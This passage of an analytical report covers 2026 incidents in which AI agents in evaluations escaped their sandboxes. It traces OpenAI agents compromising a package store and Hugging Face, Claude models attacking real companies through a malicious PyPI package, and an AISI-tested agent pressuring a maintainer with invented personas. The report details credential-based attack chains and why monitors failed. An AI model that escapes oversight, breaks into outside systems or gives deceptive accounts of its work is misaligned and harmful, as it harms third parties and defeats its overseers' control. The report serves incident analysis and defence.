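On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network for available services. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Scanning may have seemed normal for a cybersecurity test, since the agents' job was to attack something. But the agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before, and stopping the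 evaluation at that point could have prevented the first confirmed run of their scripts two days later.

After the 4 July outage, responders found clear evidence that somebody had taken over the store with administrator rights. OpenAI repaired the flaw responsible but did not address the behaviour that had led agents to attack the store, so agents that had broken into one version were likely to try again with the next. When evaluations resumed on 7 July, the agents could still contact a store that had an internet connection.

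The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI "knew in late May" about its models reaching the internet. One team knew, but the information apparently did not reach the people who later needed it. OpenAI's technical report says the early signals "could have" prompted an earlier response, while its companion summary says they "should have". "Should have" seems fairer for the June alert, because responders had already identified the board and how agents were using it to move through the network.

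Even on 19 July, responders only began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, five and a half hours after the monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03. In that time, agents read the 956 secrets, gained root on the store's machine and created another administrator account.

### Clean-up and redesign

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and shut down six groups of containers that agents had started. OpenAI then began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. Deleting the accounts would not have been enough, because an agent with the stolen signing key could have made new administrator credentials.

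OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it. The company had reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but it then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

Under the new design, high-risk agents cannot have internet access, directly or through another service. This addresses the first step in the chain, where two permitted connections combined into a forbidden one. Some agents can still use a cached internet service when a task needs it, so OpenAI must make sure this service does not become a new way out. High-risk code must run in virtual machines, with one layer of network controls around each sandbox and an independent layer around the cluster. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network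 limits, and using its own models to search for gaps.

During training and evaluations, OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning and actions of tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule could have stopped the agents after the alert on 19 July, before they read the secrets. It is less clear that it would have helped on 27 June, when staff correctly identified the activity and decided that it could continue. It would have helped then only if staff had treated a real attack that seemed expected as a reason to pause.

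OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company had used behaviour from the incident to improve its monitoring methods. Testing the monitors on a different kind of chain would give more independent evidence.

The changes have slowed OpenAI's research. On 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested smaller ones. OpenAI is also adding graders that check how an agent completed a task and reward the agent for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. With such a grader, the agent with the timestamp task could have earned its reward by reporting that the site had no way to set the time.

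## From a dataset upload to cluster administration at Hugging Face

The agents that escaped through OpenAI's package store entered Hugging Face by uploading a dataset, which the site's users do every day. Between 11 and 13 July 2026 they ran code on 41 of the company's production workers, listed about 54 clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found that they went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

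Hugging Face told its users about the intrusion on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents were responsible. On 27 July it published a longer technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). These accounts and OpenAI's agree on the main steps but differ on some details.

### Clusters and service accounts

Hugging Face ran its clusters with Kubernetes, software that decides which machine runs each program and keeps the programs in separate containers. Copies of a program, called workers, processed the datasets that users uploaded.

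A program in a cluster often has to prove its identity to other parts of the system, which it does with a credential for its service account. An intruder who takes over the program can read that credential and then do anything the account is permitted to do. A cluster administrator can do far more, such as start programs on any machine and read the passwords and keys stored in the cluster.

### From an upload to running code

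The agents first set up a base outside OpenAI. On 9 July they took over a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public without a login. They did not break into Modal's own platform. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), this sandbox had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster. The agents therefore had to go in through something that Hugging Face accepted from the public.

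On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset. It confirmed that they allowed uploads and posted the credentials on the agents' message board. The agents could therefore upload without opening their own accounts, which seems to have been difficult. According to METR, agents tried to create accounts, and OpenAI has not seen any attempt succeed. Revoking the 14 credentials might only have delayed the attack, because other OpenAI agents had found six exposed credentials in May.

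Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a worker return some of its own files, because the worker relied on the dataset's description of where its data was stored. The files contained credentials for Hugging Face's production environment, which the agent obtained without running a command. Like Tymshare's compiler, the worker was a confused deputy, since it could open files that the uploader could not. METR found that after a second agent reproduced the trick and posted it on the board, hundreds of agents dropped other projects and joined the attack.

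That afternoon, an agent used a separate flaw in the same processing service to run code on a worker. The service treated part of a dataset's settings as instructions, much as Cursor had treated project settings that its agent wrote.

The agents then installed a small control program on the workers. It collected commands from a public Hugging Face dataset and posted the results there, so the agents didn't have to contact the workers directly. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* notes that the agents never set up their own server and relied on reputable public services instead. Traffic to such sites doesn't set off alarms for suspicious addresses.

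### How credentials opened the rest

After this, the agents moved mainly by using credentials. One agent used a compromised worker's access to enter a more privileged program, then gained root on the machine running it. noze dates this to 19:53 UTC on 11 July and says the agents spread to eleven machines.

Late that evening, an agent used a worker's service account to read the credential of a connector for the tool Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters. According to noze, several clusters shared this connector, and a set-up error had given its account full administrator rights. Because these clusters all accepted the same credential, the agent didn't need to find a flaw in each one.

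In the notation of the earlier attack graphs, the lapse looks like this:

`administers(agent, cluster) :- has(agent, key), accepts_as_admin(cluster, key)`

Stealing one shared key satisfies the first condition for every cluster that accepts it. If every cluster had its own key, the agents would have had to steal a new one each time. Sharing a key also helps the defender, since revoking it closes all of these routes at once, provided the agents have not already collected other keys.

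The tool listed 54 clusters as destinations, but the agents did not control all of them. OpenAI confirms administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and describes that access as read-only. Early on 12 July, however, agents also started programs in two other clusters, one of them with access to the underlying machine's files, so they could change parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure as well as inspect it.

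By then the agents were collecting more credentials than they needed. They took the key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, so they could create valid tokens instead of stealing them. Other agents would also create their own tokens at OpenAI a week later. The agents at Hugging Face also took a key for the company's private network and used it to enrol their outside sandbox as a company machine. noze reports that this gave them a route to 181 devices. It also got them past the network restrictions around the code repositories.

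On 13 July an agent changed a private source repository, proposed the change for review and triggered the repository's automatic tests. METR says the agent gave the change an innocuous and inaccurate description. The proposal was closed before anything reached Hugging Face's products.

The controls in this table are partly inferred from the fixes and priorities that Hugging Face has described.

| What the agents gained | Lapse | Control that would have stopped the step |
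|---|---|---|
| Uploads under other people's names | User credentials left in a public dataset | Finding and revoking exposed credentials |
| A worker's files, including credentials | A service that trusted a dataset's description of itself | Refusing references to anything outside the dataset |
| Code execution on workers | A service that treated dataset settings as instructions | Handling the settings only as data |
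| Root on the machine beneath a worker | A worker that could obtain more powerful credentials | Blocking workers from the machine's credentials, and tighter service accounts |
| Administration of other clusters | One shared credential with full rights | A separate credential with few rights for each cluster |
| Tokens of the agents' own making | A signing key stored where a compromised program could read it | Keeping the key out of reach of ordinary programs |
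| Changes to source code | A stored credential with write access | Short-lived, read-only credentials |

The first three controls would have kept the agents out or confined them to reading a few files. The others limit what an intruder can do once it is running code on a worker. Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing and replaced the affected credentials. According to noze, Hugging Face also blocked workers across the cluster from reaching the service that issues the machines' credentials.

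### How many failures a successful chain contains

Hugging Face recovered part of the agents' logs from the sandbox the agents had used as a base and matched them to its own records. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions and sorted them into roughly 6,280 groups. Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613, which equals the sum of noze's daily figures.

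| Day in July | Actions | Share | Main activity, according to noze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | 21% | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a base |
| 10 | 1,135 | 6% | Reconnaissance |
| 11 | 7,677 | 44% | Spreading through the cluster and network |
| 12 | 3,892 | 22% | Using stolen credentials and reaching source code |
| 13 | 1,130 | 6% | Removing data, keeping access and cleaning up |

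More than a quarter of the actions came before 11 July, when the agents first got anything out of Hugging Face's internal systems. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company as saying that "most actions went nowhere". The agents tried many paths that failed, changed channels when blocked and returned to earlier leads. They made enough attempts to find one chain that worked.

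Failures on this scale affect how an analyst should calculate the risk of a chain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chain has five steps and that each attempt at a step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. An attacker with one attempt at each step has a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of completing the chain, which is practically zero. But an attacker who keeps what it has gained and can retry the next step needs only

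1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p₅ = 5,000

attempts on average. All but five of them fail, and the attacker still reaches the goal.

The calculation assumes that the agents keep their progress after each failure. Many of their working environments were short-lived, and Hugging Face notes that each one started from scratch. But the agents could rebuild their tools and continue, because stolen credentials still worked and they could read what other agents had learned on the message board. Short-lived credentials would have forced them to repeat earlier steps, bringing their odds closer to those of a single uninterrupted run.

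Each failed attempt also gives a defender another chance to notice the attack. If each of the 4,995 failed attempts had a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 99%. Hugging Face's security tools did raise alerts, but it was difficult to get a person to act on them in time.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face said in its first disclosure that it had detected the attack largely with AI. It uses a language model to separate security signals from everyday noise, and the connections between those signals revealed the intrusion. Later accounts are more critical. noze says that several tools produced signals during the attack but nobody raised their priority, so the signals were not connected in time. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says the system did connect the signals but failed to alert the staff on call.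 SANS, a security training organisation, adds that each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation.

These accounts differ on whether the software connected the evidence during the attack, but all of them describe a failure to escalate. Hugging Face's fix also suggests such a failure, since the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week". The busiest day of the attack, 11 July, was a Saturday.

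The last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut the agents' network access. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that the company believed it had caught the attack before "the initiating humans" became involved. OpenAI's disclosure soon showed that there were no such humans. The agents' activity had already begun to fall before they were shut out. METR found that a large share of their runs, including those of all the main coordinators it had identified, ended around the start of 12 July, but it could not establish why. The drop is therefore weak evidence that Hugging Face's defences were working.

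*Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, Swarm traces' independent investigation of the public evidence from September, reports that the agents also ignored a warning from the company.

Investigators then had to find out what the agents had taken. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack material. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would normally take days. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. A company that stopped there would have left the other three quarters valid, and one overlooked credential can be enough to restart an attack.

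At first, neither company knew that they were investigating the same agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 20 July, while investigating the takeover of its own cluster, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, and its investigators had found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package store.

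### What the agents reached and what they did not

Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). Its published packages and container images were also clean. It found that the agents had accessed customer content in only five datasets, which appeared to hold challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related test. The agents also read operational data about searches, but no other customer records.

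SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* explains that OpenAI's agents reached a smaller internal database that served the datasets. OpenAI had initially said they breached Hugging Face's production database, but that database accepted connections only over private links and from approved addresses, and it rejected the agents' connections. According to noze, the agents read the smaller database but did not write to it, and network records rule out bulk copying.

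noze says a review found no unauthorised changes to source code, but OpenAI's August report describes the change that an agent made on 13 July. Both could be right if the review covered only the code that remained, because the branch containing the change was deleted without being merged. OpenAI also says that agents read ten protected rows of a model evaluation dataset and downloaded a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account. These may be among the five datasets, but OpenAI does not say so.

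The agents' goals also limited the damage to customers. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read their reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Either way, other customers' models were of little use to them. An intruder looking for something to sell could have done more damage with the same access, so the harm done is a poor measure of how serious the chain was.

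### GPT-5.6 Sol and the internal model

The internal research model went much further than the other OpenAI model. Its agents built the main chain, from the first file disclosure to root access on a machine and the connector credential. They also got into Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging.

One GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced the code execution on a different worker and obtained temporary credentials for the machine that worker ran on, which let it read information about the machine and the worker. It also tried to list more of the cluster and read the cluster's stored secrets, but was denied access. Other Sol agents used less technical methods. One copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one, and another used a credential it had found on the message board to read the ten protected rows.

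The incident doesn't show whether the internal model was the better attacker, because nobody set it up to compare the two models. The internal model's training in persistence and teamwork may have made it better, though OpenAI describes the two as similar in scale. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal model and about 5% on Sol. Suppose that one agent reaches each of five milestones and that every agent is equally likely to be the one. Agents on the internal model would then reach all five with a probability of 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, even if the two models were equally capable. The probability would be higher if reaching one milestone helped the same agent reach the next.

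The agents also shared their discoveries, so their results were not independent. Sol executed code using a method that another agent had already found, which is weak evidence of whether Sol could have found it alone. The refusal doesn't show whether Sol had reached the limit of its ability or had started with a less useful credential. OpenAI had also trained the internal model while agents could use the earlier message board and reach the internet, so the model may have learned to look for such openings.

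A fair test would give each model its own isolated copy of the same system, with equal starting access, time and number of attempts. METR could not run one because OpenAI had deactivated the internal model and restricted access to it. The results are also little evidence of how Sol behaves when customers use it, because OpenAI ran both models with reduced safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in its products could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

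### Were the weaknesses ordinary?

Several security writers think little about the intrusion was new apart from its pace. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says that once the agents could run code, they advanced mainly by using exposed service credentials. It identifies the attacker's speed and autonomy as the new elements. SC Media similarly says the attack required no new class of vulnerability. noze considers three misconfigurations more important than the unknown software flaws: the connector with full rights, the readable signing key and the network key left in a working environment.

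Hugging Face largely agrees, calling the individual weaknesses familiar and saying a capable human could have found and used them. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) draws a harsher lesson from the same timeline: the best models without safeguards will find a way in if one exists.

There is good evidence that the weaknesses were ordinary. Shared administrator credentials and long-lived keys were a problem well before AI agents, and the remedies in the table would have worked just as well against a human attacker. The claim about speed is plausible but harder to judge without knowing how long a human team would have taken on the same route. Hundreds of agents also worked in parallel during the 13 hours, so that figure does not show how fast one agent would have been.

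Besides working fast, the agents worked together. METR describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and coordinators that assigned work to others. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a collective of automated agents attacking without authorisation. A group like this can follow thousands of leads that a human intruder would drop as not worth the time, including a credential that somebody left in a public dataset.

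Ordinary controls worked where Hugging Face had them. The main database rejected connections from unrecognized addresses, and the cluster denied Sol's requests for secrets that its credentials did not cover. Retrying does not get agents past a rule that is applied the same way every time, unless they can find a credential that satisfies it.

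## Claude evaluations that reached real companies through an open network path

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Within a day it found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The test machines had internet access that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew about, so the models didn't need a new software flaw to get out.

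Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the tests as capture-the-flag exercises. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where the model could look. The environment did have internet access, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

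The real organisations' defences were also weak. Claude got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting poor passwords and services that required no login. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access and found six that had led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six were runs of the same exercise and affected the same company. This rate is useful because most accounts of such incidents don't give the total number of runs, but it is a poor estimate of how often a model will attack a real target.

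The earlier search had also missed some runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as severe. The total then stood at seven runs. A rate of seven in 481 million means little, because the wider search included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity.

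The rate also combines runs that went normally with runs in which the model was stuck. In the exercise that accounts for four of the six runs, Claude had failed to get the flag from its intended target. In a fifth run, the test system shut the target down after 24 hours. Anthropic has not said how many of the 141,006 runs combined an open connection with a failing task. If there were 141, a figure made up for illustration, these five runs would be 3.5% of them.

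### A package on a public registry

The remaining run, by Claude Mythos 5, produced the longest chain. The model reached the internet early, using credentials it found in the exercise. It then read instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package did not exist, so Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious one under that name and wait for the company to install it. Anthropic is unsure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution but considers it plausible.

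Mythos 5 spent most of the run trying to get a PyPI account. It needed an email address, and to get one it needed a phone number. It tried to find money to pay for a number but couldn't. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted, opened an account and published the package.

Fifteen real systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its credentials when it ran the package, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. The session ended while the model was preparing another package.

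Anthropic says PyPI removed the package automatically in less than an hour. In *Edition 14*, the journalist Hakan (2026) reports that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes, according to the registry's public records. The records also show 19 downloads that day, which could have come from 15 systems if some downloaded it more than once. But the headline of Hakan's related newspaper story credits a man from Vienna with stopping the package. If the removal depended on somebody noticing, the next malicious package might stay up longer.

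| Link in the chain | Whose lapse | Control that would have stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| The test machine could reach the internet | Anthropic and Irregular | Checking every route out before the test |
| The prompt wrongly ruled out internet access and set no limits | Anthropic | Naming the permitted targets and forbidding all others |
| Mythos 5 explained away signs that the registry was real | Anthropic, which trained the model | Training models to stop when they may be harming outsiders |
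| The run continued for hours unnoticed | Anthropic and Irregular | A live monitor that can end a run |
| A new account could publish to everyone | Arguably nobody's, since PyPI is open by design | Checking packages before release |
| The scanner exposed a credential to the package | The security company | Keeping credentials away from untrusted code |
| The credential opened a live database | The security company | A credential limited to the scanner's own work |

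The controls in the last three rows are inferred from Anthropic's description. In the notation of the earlier attack graphs, the theft of the credential looks like this:

`obtains(agent, credential) :- can_publish(agent, registry), runs_packages_from(scanner, registry), can_read(scanner, credential)`

A different party controls each of the three conditions. Anthropic and Irregular could have kept the agent away from the registry, PyPI decides who may publish, and the security company decides what its scanner can read. Any of them could have broken the chain, but none could have mapped the whole attack path beforehand, because Anthropic didn't know that the scanner existed and the security company had no reason to expect an attack from another firm's safety test. A tool such as MulVAL can find a path only through systems that somebody has described in its input. When a chain crosses company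 boundaries, each company has to protect its own part as if the others had failed.

Irregular also contributed to the four break-ins in one exercise by giving its fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address. After failing to get the flag from the simulated company, Claude Opus 4.7 found the real one online and attacked it. In the most aggressive of the four runs, it downloaded the users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted an account.

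### How three models reacted to signs of a real target

Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. After losing its target, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

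In July Anthropic wrote that this pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, since the internal model was the newest of the three. But it cautioned that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison, and that it would need more tests to be confident.

That caution was justified. For its September assessment, Anthropic restarted the models from saved points in the transcripts, sometimes after changing the text they had just read.

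| Model | Reaction in the original run | Result when Anthropic replayed the run |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Saw that the target was real and continued | More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the rate of contact with its system from 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction cut it to zero |
| Mythos 5 | Suspected that the internet was real, then dismissed the idea | More evidence made it likelier to say that the target might be real, but no less likely to act. Only an explicit statement that the registry's server was on the public internet stopped the planned upload |
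| Internal research model | Recognised a real company and stopped | It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays |

The internal model's good behaviour may therefore have been luck. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If the model tends to repeat the same reasoning, it might never stop.

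Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly out of context. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the run, one at a time, and they classified 79% as signs of a real system. During the run itself, Mythos 5 clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions.

The replays also cast doubt on Anthropic's suggestion in July that Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. These replays started close to harmful actions, so a clear rule at the outset might work better. But the affected runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which gives a model a long time to drift from its instructions.

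Letting a model give up may be more effective. Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with an added instruction saying the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried unprompted to end its task eight times after accidentally cutting off its own target, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the run going. It then broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

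### An operational failure or an alignment failure?

In its July post, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test. In the prompt, the models were told they were offline and asked to attack a target. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing target doesn't prove that the exercise has gone wrong. Anthropic also found no model pursuing a goal of its own.

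Outside commentators disagreed about whether the disclosure was part of a pattern. Willison (2026) wrote that, after OpenAI's incident, "This is turning into something of a pattern." The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argued that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

In September Anthropic revised its July diagnosis, saying it had been wrong to describe Claude's beliefs so confidently when its only evidence was Claude's own account of them. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* points out that the first diagnosis relied on the models' written reasoning, while the second also used replays and measurements of the models' internal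 activity. Anthropic considers those internal measurements only weak evidence.

Anthropic also found a possible contributing cause in how it trained Mythos 5. It had left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, because its staff preferred using the version without them and the company worried that they made the model lazy. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake.

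Differences between models also count against a purely operational explanation. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built so that the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The absolute rates are hard to interpret, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they concluded that the environment was fake. But the models should have behaved more alike if the set-up were the whole explanation.

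Both diagnoses fit an attack graph in which compromise requires both an open connection and a model willing to misuse it. Sealing the network would have prevented all four incidents regardless of the model, and Anthropic still says so. That remedy is unavailable when an agent needs the internet to do its work.

### The UK test in which internet access was deliberate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given its agents internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour.

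AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

AISI's overall rate of 8.2% is about 1,900 times Anthropic's one in 23,500, but the two measure different things. AISI included failed attempts and examined a single evaluation in which every agent had internet access, whereas Anthropic counted only successful break-ins across a much broader set of tests. AISI's runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

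In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably "genuinely real". The agent apparently still treated the developers as part of the exercise. AISI says it can't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

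The chain ended when the maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases this depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. It had never told the agents to avoid real people, because it thought models with safety training didn't need such instructions. Some prompts also misled agents into thinking the task had no permitted solution. That can't be the full explanation, since agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

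Anthropic later examined this incident too. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company judged the model's overreach and dishonesty severe. But Anthropic had found no attempt to conceal evidence in its own four incidents.

### Later changes and the outside review

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It paused its cybersecurity tests and added a classifier that blocks escape attempts and unexpected internet access, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its high-risk internal tests into stronger isolation.

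Outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to several practices. By default, they should seal the environment off from the internet and verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that the task is solvable, and monitor each run live. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. Such a claim can be false, as it was here, and the model may then explain away evidence against it.

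Anthropic tested an existing monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 run. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Auto mode, the Claude Code classifier described earlier, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise. The new live classifier reliably caught the behaviour in Anthropic's tests, though the company built it after the incidents.

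Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI also plans a METR review. METR does not appear to have published findings from either by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, drew only on a separate Anthropic report. Until METR reports, the explanation of the four incidents comes mostly from Anthropic's own analysis. Outsiders can check part of it because Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, which Hakan puts at 1,022 pages.

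## How severity scores treat chained weaknesses

Many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to decide which software flaws to repair first. Microsoft used it to score the Copilot flaw 7.8. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams, maintains the system. CVSS suits single flaws better than chains, and it has no setting for much of what made the chains at OpenAI and Hugging Face dangerous.

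### What a base score measures

An analyst produces a base score by answering a fixed set of questions. Some are about how hard the attack is, such as whether it works over a network, requires an account, or depends on a user's action. Others are about how much the attacker could read, change or disrupt. A formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10. Scores are Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0.

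The scores reflect expert opinion, not measured losses or attack rates. FIRST's working group sorted about 15 million possible answer sets into 270 groups, according to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023). Experts compared the groups, and the team ranked them with the method used to rank chess players. Five members then set the boundaries between the severity bands. An 8 is therefore worse than a 4 in the experts' judgement, but that doesn't mean it is twice as likely or twice as costly.

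FIRST warns that the base score measures severity, not risk. Users are supposed to adjust it for known attacks and for their own systems, but the US National Vulnerability Database, run by NIST, supplies only base scores, so companies that use them have to make those adjustments themselves.

A CVSS base score is meant to be the same for every user of a product. Whether a second flaw is present on the same machine varies by company, so it should not affect the score. Older CVSS documentation, quoted in LevelBlue's *CVSS for Penetration Test Results*, told analysts to ignore any interaction between flaws.

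FIRST also tells analysts to count harm only up to the last outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve. In its example, a web server reveals the administrator's password to anyone who sends the right request. The analyst counts only the password's disclosure, because the attacker may have nowhere to use it. But if a user who is already logged in to a machine obtains its administrator password, the analyst counts full control. Under this rule, an analyst scoring the flaw that let agents read a worker's files at Hugging Face would count only the exposure of those files, even though they contained credentials for the production environment.

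### FIRST's example of a chain

FIRST gives guidance on "vulnerability chaining", though it says this is not a formal metric. An analyst may combine flaws when one satisfies the prerequisite of another. The combined score uses the least restrictive attack conditions and the most serious harm.

| | Who can attack | Harm to the system | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw A | Someone with an ordinary account on the machine | Severe | 8.5 (High) |
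| Flaw B | A stranger on the network, with some unwitting help from a user | Limited | 5.3 (Medium) |
| B followed by A | The same stranger, with the same help | Severe | 8.7 (High) |

FIRST publishes a score only for A's settings. The scores for B and the chain come from entering FIRST's settings for each into the version 4.0 formula.

The chain scores only 0.2 more than A alone, so the combined score adds little for a company already planning to repair A. It matters more when deciding whether to repair B. A company that repairs only High flaws would leave B in place, and a stranger could then take over the machine if the company couldn't repair A quickly.

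The method does not account for the length of a chain. A seven-step chain scores the same as a two-step chain if both start with the same conditions and end in the same harm. On an attack graph, by contrast, each uncertain step lowers the chance of success. Ignoring length is reasonable for attackers who can keep retrying, as the agents at Hugging Face did, but it exaggerates the danger from an attacker with one attempt.

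The rule of using the least restrictive conditions works in FIRST's example because B, the easier flaw to reach, comes first. It can fail when the harder step comes first. Suppose an intruder needs physical access to a machine to steal a password but can then use the password over the network. The least restrictive condition is network access, but someone with only network access could not start the chain. The analyst should take the conditions from the first step in the chain.

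FIRST asks analysts to list every flaw in a chain with its own score. Analysts may also name a general class of flaw that often starts such chains. For an agent, that class could be prompt injection, so an advisory could warn about the combination without describing a particular attack.

### Effects on other systems

Version 3.1 of CVSS had a single setting, Scope, for whether a flaw affected anything beyond the vulnerable component. Version 4.0 replaced it with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to "subsequent systems". For example, if a flaw in a virtual machine lets an attacker delete files on the host computer, the analyst now rates the damage to the virtual machine and the host separately.

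A flaw that gives any logged-in remote user full control of one machine scores 8.7. If it also does serious harm to other systems, it scores 9.4.

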